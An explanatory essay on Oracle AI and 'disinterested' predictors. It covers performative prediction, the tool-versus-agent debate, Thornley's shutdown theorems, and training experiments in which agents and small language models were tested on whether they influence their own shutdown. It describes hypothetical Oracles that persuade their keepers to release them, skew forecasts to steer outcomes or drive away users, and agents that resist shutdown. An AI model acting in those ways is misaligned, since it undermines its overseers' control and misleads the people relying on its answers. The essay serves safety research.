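# AI systems with no preference over the consequences of their answers

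## Question-answering AI and the effects of its answers

In writing on AI safety, an Oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A Predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or estimates of facts and events, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the price of wheat in March. A Predictor that does nothing else is also an Oracle.

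Designers limit a system to answering questions as a safety measure. A very capable AI with bad goals could do great damage if it were free to act, and restricting its actions looks easier than fixing its goals. But people ask questions in order to act on the answers, so the answers still affect what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with a deliberately pessimistic model. They assume that the "box" around the system is perfect, so only its answers get out. They also assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead the system's keepers to release it, and that release brings the highest reward available. Any system that maximises reward will then give that answer, whatever the question.

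Nobody knows whether such a reply exists for any real system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it does because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones. Even without that assumption, a truthful answer from a system with no goal of escaping still affects the world, and the effect grows the more people trust the answer.

Long before AI existed, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority and reach would alter the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea from there to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change the course of events. An answer is public in this sense if even one person reads it and acts on it. A prediction whose publication changes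 the thing predicted is now called "performative". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds election predictions, which influence turnout, and climate forecasts, which shape policy.

### Four channels of influence

Suppose an Oracle publishes a forecast that a shipping company's share price, now 100 euros, will be 120 euros in three months.

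An answer's most direct effect is on whether it turns out to be true. Investors who trust a price forecast of 120 buy, which raises the price and makes 120 more likely. A forecast of 80 might have pushed the price down instead.

The forecast also affects which questions people ask later. Clients who made money on it come back with more questions about shipping shares, while clients who lost money leave, so their questions on other subjects stop too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study this effect in a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The essay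 *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a version of this problem in which an Oracle's replies manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions.

The forecast can also affect the system's own future. If the share does reach 120, the bank that runs the Oracle may give it more computing power and data. If the share falls to 60, the bank may replace the Oracle. Engineers may also train the next version on market data that the forecast helped produce. Release from the box in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model is an extreme case of such an effect.

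The last channel is the wider world. With its share price high, the shipping company borrows against its shares and orders two new vessels. A rival loses its backers and shuts a terminal, and the surrounding town loses its main employer. The Oracle's score for its forecast need not reflect any of these effects, yet they may account for most of the good or harm the forecast does.

The channels overlap. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that changes in the world can make questions about it easier to answer. For instance, a bankrupt company's share price is very predictable. Distinguishing the channels is still useful because a design can close one and leave another open. If the bank scores each forecast separately and then wipes the system's memory, the Oracle has nothing to gain from later questions, but it may still gain from moving the price.

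Influence is also different from an incentive to influence. As Krueger and colleagues use the terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when the behaviour would raise its score, and it pursues the incentive when it behaves that way. Influence on its own can be welcome. In their example, a collision alarm predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the crash does not happen. They also distinguish a system with no incentive to change its users' preferences from one with an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. The second system would also have a stake in its users' preferences, and might resist changes that come about through good arguments or new evidence.

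### Utility, scores and causes

Arguments about Oracles use concepts from decision theory, the study of choice. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. Suppose a forecasting program gets a utility of 1 if the price lands within five euros of its forecast and 0 otherwise. If it assigns a 60% chance of success to a forecast of 120 and a 30% chance to a forecast of 110, the expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.3, so a program that maximises expected utility prints 120. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the classical definition of a rational agent as an entity that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences, and that chooses its actions to further its interests. The words "as though" mean that the definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require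 feelings or an inner life.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that the forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports its true belief. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the actual price and o is the forecast. If a forecaster considers prices of 110 and 130 equally likely, its best report is the average, 120, which misses by 10 either way, for an expected score of −100. Reporting 130 would be exactly right half the time and miss by 20 the other half, for an expected score of −200. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be best only if the report doesn't affect the price, and a forecast that investors read and act on may affect it.

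A causal diagram shows which things affect which, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the shipping example one arrow runs from the company's earnings to the price, and another from the earnings to the forecast, because the Oracle has read the accounts. A third path runs from the forecast through investors' purchases to the price:

earnings → price

earnings → forecast → purchases → price

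Krueger and colleagues use such diagrams to identify incentives. A system may have an incentive to influence anything downstream of its output. In this simple diagram, purchases and the price lie downstream of the forecast. Earnings lie upstream, so no forecast can change them.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, while an observation only reads its value. Somebody who observes a forecast of 120 can infer that investors will buy and that the accounts probably look healthy. If an engineer overrides the Oracle and types in 120 by hand (do(forecast = 120)), investors still buy, but the forecast is no longer evidence about the accounts. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened, given what actually happened, if one thing had been different. For example, if the forecast was 120 and the price reached 119, one counterfactual question is what the price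 would have been if nobody had read the forecast, with the company's actual accounts held fixed.

### Oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), was the first long treatment of these systems. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed. Since a general solution had proved hard to find, they examined an AI that only answers questions, called an Oracle, and found considerable difficulties even there. They discussed physical confinement, the risk that an Oracle would talk its operators into things, and which questions are safe to ask. They also considered utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to a utility function so that the system expects the same value whether or not some event occurs.

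In May of the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that people who discussed Oracles always imagined an agent, either a hostile one locked in a box or a friendly one with a utility function that made it "wish" to be helpful. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the objection, which was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky argued that ordinary software is neither kind of agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and nothing in that process favours tricking the driver. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any set of actions, but said that no such function drives it.

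Karnofsky distinguished an agent from a "tool" by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given their data, but the agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises it for the user. Programmers can replace the second step and keep the first as long as they can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all modern software. He considered it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting something.

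In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky had argued that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because finding a good answer among all possible answers is itself a powerful search for something. Karnofsky found this vague, and it is vague as a reply to the Google Maps example. Yudkowsky's direct response, later in 2012, was more specific. He allowed that a planning Oracle might turn out to be the best design, but questioned the seemingly harmless step of summarising the result for the user. Suppose the program's answer is that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. No human can check the claim by reading it, so the program has to select an explanation by some criterion. If the criterion is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs, or be pleased with the result, then the program is choosing its words for their effect on a reader.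 In one example from the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the program's criterion because the disease is gone at no cost.

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* also found a gap in the calculating step. To score an action, the program has to predict the consequences of either do(humans carry out the action) or do(this computation outputs the action). A tool that gives investment advice could calculate what happens if the client buys the share, or what happens if the screen shows the word "buy", which includes the chance that the client tells ten friends. Only the second calculation includes the effects of giving the answer, but both fit the plain-English description of a tool. Karnofsky was right that a program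 can calculate without executing, and that much software already does. But the label "tool" doesn't specify whether the effects of an answer influence the choice of that answer, which is what one would want to know about an Oracle.

### Why designers want indifference

It is hard to make a powerful agent safe by giving it good values, because nobody knows how to write them down. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared". Small errors in specifying them may matter a great deal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that even innocuous-seeming goals can lead a capable agent to preserve itself and seek power, since both help it achieve almost any other goal.

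A system that ranks the consequences of its answers as exactly equal would avoid this problem, because it has no reason to skew an answer toward any of them, and its designers need not first settle which consequences are good. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this indifference to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whatever the moral character of the person asleep under the tree. An indifferent Oracle would forecast 120 for the shipping share because the evidence pointed to 120, and would not raise the forecast to save the town with the terminal or lower it to ruin the town.

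An Oracle with no preference over the consequences of its answers might still be able to predict what its forecast would do to a town. Its answers can also cause harm, since an accurate forecast can bankrupt a company, and a user with bad intentions can misuse an accurate answer.

The idea has returned in the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In February 2025 his group proposed the Scientist AI, a question-answering system without goals of its own, and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it (LawZero, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the system's central component, the Predictor, "disinterested", meaning that it has no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about. The training process is meant to give it this property.

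## What "no preference over consequences" could mean

The simplest way to give a system no preferences would be to give it a constant utility function. Suppose the Oracle from the shipping example assigns a utility of 7 to every possible outcome. If it forecasts a price of 120 euros, it expects a utility of 7, because every outcome that might follow is worth 7 and so is any average of them. It expects the same from a forecast of 80, a forecast of a million, a string of random letters or a blank page. In symbols, if U(w) = c for every outcome w, the expected utility of any answer a is

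Σ P(w | do(a)) × c = c

because the probabilities add up to 1.

This Oracle has no reason to ruin the town with the terminal, but it also has no reason to tell the truth, because maximising a constant doesn't favour any answer. If it does print its honest estimate, it does so because of some other rule in the program, such as "when all answers tie, print the most probable one", and safety then depends on that rule.

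Indifference therefore has to be partial to be useful. The system must rank outcomes only by whether its answer was correct, not by the answer's other effects. Two futures in which the forecast misses by five euros should count as equal, even if the town thrives in one and empties in the other. Correctness is hard to separate from the answer's effects, though, because the forecast affects the share price that determines whether it was correct.

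### Five readings

The meaning of "no preference over consequences" depends on where designers look for partial indifference. They could look in the system's utility function, the causes of its reward, the way it picks an answer, its training or the structure of its preferences.

| Reading | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value by compensation | An added term makes the system expect the same utility from each outcome | It gives something up to get one of the outcomes |
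| Reward out of causal reach | Nothing the answer affects has any effect on the system's reward | People use the answer differently and the reward changes |
| Consequence-blindness | The system picks its answer without taking any account of the answer's influence | The answer changes when only its expected influence changes |
| No selection for consequences | Training never favoured an answer because of what it brought about | Different effects of past answers would have produced a different system |
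| Preferential gap | The system has no preference, and a small bonus need not create one | Any small bonus settles the choice |

A weather model that prints the chance of rain tomorrow meets several of these conditions without any effort by its designers. Printing "70%" doesn't change the weather, so the model can't improve its score by influencing the outcome. The model has variables for pressure and moisture but none for its own forecast, which makes it consequence-blind. It learned from old weather records, which no forecast could alter. Compensation doesn't apply, since the model puts no values on outcomes for a designer to balance. A preferential gap is hard to look for because the model always prints the same number for the same data.

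A weather program's indifference to consequences is partly luck. If the same software predicts traffic, a forecast of a clear road can draw enough drivers to fill it. The forecast then changes the outcome it is scored against, even though the program still doesn't consider its effects. If the weather office keeps whichever version of the model brought the most visitors to its website, it is selecting for the consequences of forecasts, and a version that exaggerates storms may win.

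A chess program fails most of the tests for having no preference about what happens on the board. It is scored on the result of the game, which its moves affect. It picks a move by working out the likely replies, and if it learned by playing, its training kept the habits that won. A designer could compensate it by making a loss worth as much as a win, but then any legal move would do. When two moves both lead to a certain draw, the program may pick one at random, but a slight improvement in either would decide the choice, so it has no preferential gap there. The results differ for events away from the board. A startling move may rattle a human opponent, who then plays worse, so there is a causal path from the move to the score through the opponent's nerves. A program that calculates only with positions ignores that path. It has a strong preference about the game but none about its effect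 on the opponent, so a claim of "no preference" always has to specify which outcomes it covers.

An expert witness who estimates the chance that a signature is forged knows that her estimate may send somebody to prison. She can still be consequence-blind if she sets that knowledge aside when she makes the estimate. If she receives a flat fee before the verdict, her testimony can't affect her pay, though it can still affect her reputation and her conscience. A court could try to compensate her for whatever she would lose from an acquittal, but it would have to know the amount. She may have no preference between the verdicts, and may still have none after hearing that an acquittal would get her home an hour earlier. In that case, she has a preferential gap. Her weak point is selection, because lawyers hire experts who have helped them win. Even if every expert gives an honest opinion, the ones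 in court are there because of the effects of their past opinions.

### What would count as a preference

Karnofsky granted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions. For example, one can assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of actions a program takes in its lifetime, and 0 to every other sequence. The program then maximises utility perfectly, but by the same method so does a thermostat or a falling stone. A constant utility function also fits any behaviour, because every action maximises it, so one could describe a murderous robot as having no preferences and breaking ties in a way that kills people.

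This is the rationalisation problem. Saying that a system has preferences, or that it has none, is empty until one says what behaviour would refute it. The recipe works because it lets utility attach to the program's own actions. If utility may attach only to what happens afterwards, such as the fate of the town, then indifference can be tested. The test uses pairs of cases with the same evidence about the share but different effects of the forecast on the town. If the forecast changes within a pair, the Oracle has a preference about what happens to the town. If it stays the same within each of many pairs, the claim of indifference has survived the test.

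Fornasiere and colleagues, who work at LawZero, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and favour behaviour that satisfies them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, and the researchers expect that removing any one of them removes much of the danger. The Scientist AI is supposed to have great intelligence, few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

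They count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Log likelihood is a proper scoring rule that scores a classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category. They don't count a classifier trained this way as goal-directed, because the objective follows naturally from making observations. But the classifier does have a preference if its trainers artificially give one category double weight, for example by counting each piece of spam that a spam filter misses twice.

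A chess example illustrates the problem with this line. Somebody could train a network only to classify chess moves by the probability that they lead to a win from a given position. The network learns by log likelihood, so it has no goal by LawZero's criterion. If somebody then attaches a robot arm that plays the highest-rated move, the combined system plays strong chess and prefers winning by any behavioural test, although nothing inside the network has changed.

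### Where the preference sits

A similar case with numbers helps to locate the preference. The manager of the threatened terminal asks a Predictor how likely the terminal is to be open in a year's time under each of three actions:

P(open | do(nothing)) = 0.3

P(open | do(cut fees)) = 0.6

P(open | do(sabotage the rival's cranes)) = 0.8

A short script reads these figures and carries out the action with the highest figure. Together, the Predictor and the script are an agent that reliably steers towards an open terminal and will sabotage the cranes.

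The preference is in the script, which specifies the outcome to ask about and the instruction to choose the option with the highest figure. If the manager changes "highest" to "lowest", the combined system chooses to do nothing, the option most likely to lose the terminal. The Predictor prints the same three figures in both cases. If it instead printed 0.9 for cutting fees because it foresaw the sabotage and wanted to protect the cranes, it would have a preference of its own, even if a kind one.

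So the move classifier does become part of a player, but we can still ask whether its outputs depend on what people will do with them. An indifferent Predictor's figures depend on the question and the evidence. A player chooses its outputs for their effects, so if the effects change, the outputs have to change too. The do( ) in the manager's questions matters because, without it, the right answer to whether the terminal will be open depends on what the script does next, and an accurate Predictor has to take that into account.

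Fornasiere and colleagues accept that even if a language model has no goals when it only predicts text, it can easily acquire them from the software around it or from further training. They also expect that people could misuse the Scientist AI, so they want to restrict access to it and use a filter to block questions whose answers are likely to cause serious harm.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

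An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) defines both in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The agent is indifferent if every improvement or worsening of either option, even a small bonus, would end the randomness. It has a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening would not.

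An agent that is indifferent between A and B values them equally, so if it prefers A-plus to A, it must also prefer A-plus to B. If A and B are both worth 7 and A-plus is worth 7.001, the agent picks A-plus over B every time. An agent with a gap between A and B can prefer A-plus to A without preferring it to B. In Thornley's example, a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities can represent this customer's preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint while one kind of mint exceeded the other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley sees the inability to represent them as a shortcoming of the numbers, since people choose this way all the time.

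Exact indifference is fragile because a small difference in anything else the system values can end it. Suppose a designer adjusts an Oracle so that it assigns a value of exactly 7 both to the town keeping its terminal and to the town losing it. If closing the terminal would also make next month's questions about the port slightly easier, and the Oracle values that at 0.001, it will prefer closure. A maximiser acts on a difference of 0.001 as reliably as on a difference of a thousand, unless acting itself has some disadvantage. Outcomes as complicated as the future of a town will almost never tie on everything the system values.

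An Oracle that values only correctness has fewer possible reasons to prefer one outcome to another, but correctness can still give it one. If closing the terminal would make its forecast even slightly more likely to be right, it has a reason to prefer closure, even though its utility function places no value on the town.

### The shutdown theorems

The most precise work on this fragility concerns shutdown. In a 2024 paper, Thornley described the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

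Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first of Thornley's theorems premise by premise. The agent is in a state where it can influence the button. If it leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with a probability of, say, 0.5. The agent can act to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or try to press the button itself, which raises it to 0.9. A "lottery" is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. The theorem has six premises:

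- Menu-independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Monotonicity: a higher chance of the better of two lotteries makes for a better mixture.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between two parts of a lottery that the agent ranks as equal leaves the whole equally good.
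- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would go on to choose or receive after each action, and judges the action by that.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent ranks two histories as equal if they differ only in what it tried to do to the button.

Let U be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the one it expects if somebody does. Suppose the agent prefers U. By backward induction, preventing the pressing gives a 90% chance of U and a 10% chance of P, while leaving the button alone gives a 50% chance of each. By the last premise, the agent has no objection to tampering as such, so only the probabilities matter, and by monotonicity it prevents the pressing. For the same reason, an agent that prefers P tries to press the button.

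Only an agent with no preference between U and P escapes Thornley's first theorem. The second theorem shows that such an agent is unlikely if preferences are complete, meaning that the agent has no preferential gaps. Suppose it has no preference between a certain short life and a certain long one. If the long life gets slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short life gets slightly better, the agent may seek shutdown. Only an exact tie avoids both risks, which Thornley calls a "knife edge". The third theorem covers agents that would have to give something up to influence the button.

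Thorstad questions the sixth premise but not the first five. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but drops it when its owner says so, so its preference depends on whether it has received a request. Thorstad adds a step to the model in which humans can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about human wishes will also mind disobeying a request, so it no longer ranks histories with and without tampering as equal.

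This is a good objection to the claim that the theorem proves AI systems will resist shutdown in an emergency. But it assumes that the agent already cares about human wishes, or at least dislikes the same disasters people do. Thornley wants a safeguard in case training fails to produce such an agent. Thorstad replies that the failure would have to be severe, because an agent that sometimes does what people don't want is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

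### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Because completeness makes the lack of preference fragile, Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. A trajectory is a possible sequence of the agent's states and actions that ends in shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however large a bonus is added to one of them. Thornley calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

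Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths would not simply choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley's reason is that a competent agent in the real world never picks a length outright. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and resisting only shifts probability between them. Thornley adds the premise that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one length more likely, a property Thornley calls "Neutrality". Similarly, if an ice cream shop chooses a customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference among the flavours on it won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

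For example, a badly trained agent might want only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer life with 3. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of a short life with 0 and a 90% chance of a longer life with 2, because resisting takes effort that would have made one paperclip. An ordinary maximiser resists because the expected total is higher, at 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. The neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, with 1 paperclip against 0 in a short life and 3 against 2 in a longer one, so the agent allows it.

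The argument works only if resisting shutdown sets back the agent's goals. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because it uses up time and energy that the agent could spend on those goals. The exceptions include accidents, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley also considers an agent that would treat surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. Neutrality then doesn't rule out resistance, but Thornley expects the agent to put so little effort into it that it would rarely succeed.

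With some further premises, Thornley derives a stronger condition, "Neutrality+". Under this condition, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each possible length, without weighting the lengths by their probabilities. It then behaves as a person might if they were certain they had no influence over when they die.

### Training experiments

To train an agent for POST, designers have to make random choice pay. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, put simple agents on a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best available coin is the 2 on a short run and the 3 on a long one. The agent goes through the same grid 64 times in a series and cannot tell which run it is on. For a coin of value c, it receives

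λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect on a run of that length. Suppose the first run was long. If the second is long too, the exponent is 1 − 1/2, and the agent gets about 0.95 of the basic reward. If the second is short, the exponent is −1/2, and the agent gets about 1.05. Varying the lengths therefore brings more reward, but an agent with no memory of earlier runs can't alternate on purpose. The researchers proved that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

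They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. After 131,072 runs, the agents with the new reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and nearly always pressed the button.

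Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward, but outside a toy grid nobody would know m exactly. In a separate test, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 unseen ones. With two standard learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the unseen grids. They also scored 11% and 18% higher for usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

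An agent that picks lengths at random might still accept a lower score in exchange for a longer life. The group tested this in a later round of experiments with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 500 test questions, a model could delay its shutdown in a way that raised its expected score but lowered its score at every particular length, so a neutral agent would decline. Before training, Qwen chose to influence the shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. Training roughly halved both figures, to 0.30 and 0.23. These are large drops for models that had trained only on simpler choices, but Neutrality requires a probability of zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown at all.

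The usefulness score also leaves out some lost coins. It compares the agent only with what was possible at the length it chose, so an agent can pass up a longer run with many more coins half the time without lowering its score. Thorstad points out that this loss can be made arbitrarily large by putting more coins within reach of the longer run. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be richer for not paying, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by pointing out that this reasoning overlooks the tax dodger's preference for paying and staying free over not paying and going to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between lives of different lengths to overlook. The neutral agent makes no mistake by its own standards, but Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that its owner still ends up with fewer coins.

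### From shutdown to answers

Thornley notes that conditions like POST could be useful wherever designers want an AI to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. For an Oracle, the contexts would be the states of the world that an answer might bring about, such as a share price ending at 80 or at 120, or a client staying or leaving. The Oracle should prefer the more accurate forecast within each state. It should have no preference between states, even if a small bonus is added to one of them.

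Some of the reasoning carries over well to Oracles. With a preferential gap, designers would not have to make every pair of outcomes tie exactly, which is practically impossible. An Oracle with the equivalent of Neutrality would never accept a worse forecast in every state just to make one state more likely. For example, if a client asked hard questions, it would not drive them away by giving a forecast that was bad whether they stayed or left.

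Shutdown is only one consequence, and the agents in Thornley's proposal may care about all the others. An agent that wants paperclips could let people turn it off and still turn as much of the world as it can into paperclips until they do. An Oracle would need preferential gaps between nearly all outcomes and a preference only about whether its answers are correct.

Probabilities are a harder obstacle. An agent that ignores the probabilities of its possible lifespans can still do useful work, but for an Oracle the probabilities are often the answer. Suppose the evidence gives the share a 90% chance of ending at 120 and a 10% chance of ending at 80. Under squared error, the best honest forecast is 116. An Oracle that follows Neutrality+ and gives both outcomes equal weight will minimise (120 − o)² + (80 − o)², where o is its forecast, so it will print 100 whatever the accounts show. Other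 fixed weights would change the number, but the forecast still wouldn't respond to the evidence about which outcome is more likely. The weights would have to follow the evidence about the share and leave out the forecast's own effect on it, and separating those two is most of the original problem.

Lengths are also much easier to sort than consequences, because a training program can count the steps before shutdown and adjust the reward, but it can't count what a forecast does to investors, rivals and towns. Designers would have to decide which differences between outcomes to ignore. If they ignored none, hardly any two answers would lead to the same state, and a rule against preferences between states would also forbid preferring a true answer to a false one. The Oracle would then choose its answers at random, much like the one that values everything at 7.

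## Why rewarding accuracy creates a preference over outcomes

An Oracle rewarded only for accuracy can still prefer some futures to others, because some are easier to forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how likely each of two coins is to land heads: 50% for one and 99% for the other. A common penalty for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible forecast for the fair coin, 0.5, loses 0.25 every time, while the best forecast for the biased coin loses about 0.01 on average. A forecaster who minimises the penalty and can influence which coin is tossed will favour the biased one.

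In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) argues that all strictly proper scoring rules, under which no other report scores as well as the honest one, create a preference for predictable outcomes, because scores are higher when the outcome is closer to certain. Hudson's worst-case example is that a dead human is much easier to predict than a live one.

### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose the Oracle publishes a probability p that the shipping company's share will stand above 100 euros in three months. The higher the forecast, the more investors buy, so the true probability q depends on p:

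q = 0.3 + 0.5p

A forecast of 0 gives the event a probability of 0.3, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8. The only forecast that is still correct after investors react to it is the fixed point, p = 0.6, which solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The event happens with probability q, which costs the Oracle (1 − p)², and otherwise the cost is p². The expected Brier loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

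The squared terms cancel, so the expected loss falls in a straight line as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 at the honest forecast of 0.6 and reaches its minimum, 0.20, at a forecast of 1.

The expected loss is the sum of two terms. The first, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event, so even a forecaster who knows q can't avoid it. The second, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting a probability p that differs from the true probability q.

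| Forecast p | True probability q | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Reporting 1 overstates the probability by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the Oracle's penalty. But the forecast also moves the true probability from 0.6 to 0.8, which reduces the part of the penalty due to uncertainty by 0.08. A bank that compared forecasters only by their scores would therefore rank the Oracle above an honest forecaster.

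Now suppose engineers build a system that copies observed frequencies. It starts by forecasting 0.5 for a large batch of similar shares, and 55% of them end above 100. The engineers retrain it on those results, so it forecasts 0.55, and 57.5% of the next batch end above 100. The next forecasts are 0.575 and 0.5875, and each retraining halves the remaining gap to 0.6. At 0.6, the results match the forecast, so retraining changes nothing.

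The loss-minimising Oracle steers, reporting 1 because of how that report affects the price. The retrained system has no incentive to steer, since retraining takes each batch of results as given and never compares the results that different forecasts would have produced. The system still settles on a prediction that its own influence helped make true. Half of the 60% comes from investors reacting to the forecast, and their purchases affect the rival and the town even if nothing in the system favoured that effect.

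### Stable and optimal predictions

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner helped to give these two end points their standard names in a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo, its lead author, and Tijana Zrnic. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. The "performative risk" is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

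PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model's risk is its loss on the data that it would bring about. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brought about.

In the share example, a forecast of 0.6 is stable and a forecast of 1 is optimal. The forecast of 1 is not stable because publishing it makes the event's probability 0.8, and if the probability stayed at 0.8, a report of 0.8 would lose only 0.16. But the Oracle can't get that lower loss, because publishing 0.8 would reduce the probability to 0.7. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

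Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast. The stable forecast is 0.625, which equals the true chance. The optimal forecast is 0.667, which makes the true chance 0.633. The optimal forecast is less exaggerated than in the share example because the forecast has less influence on the outcome.

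They also worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a higher γ means that the best model for any given data stands out more sharply. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

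ε < γ/β

For a single forecast under squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. This means that a change in the forecast must move the outcome by a smaller amount. In the share example, ε is 0.5, so the gap to 0.6 halves each round. "Performative Prediction" shows that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

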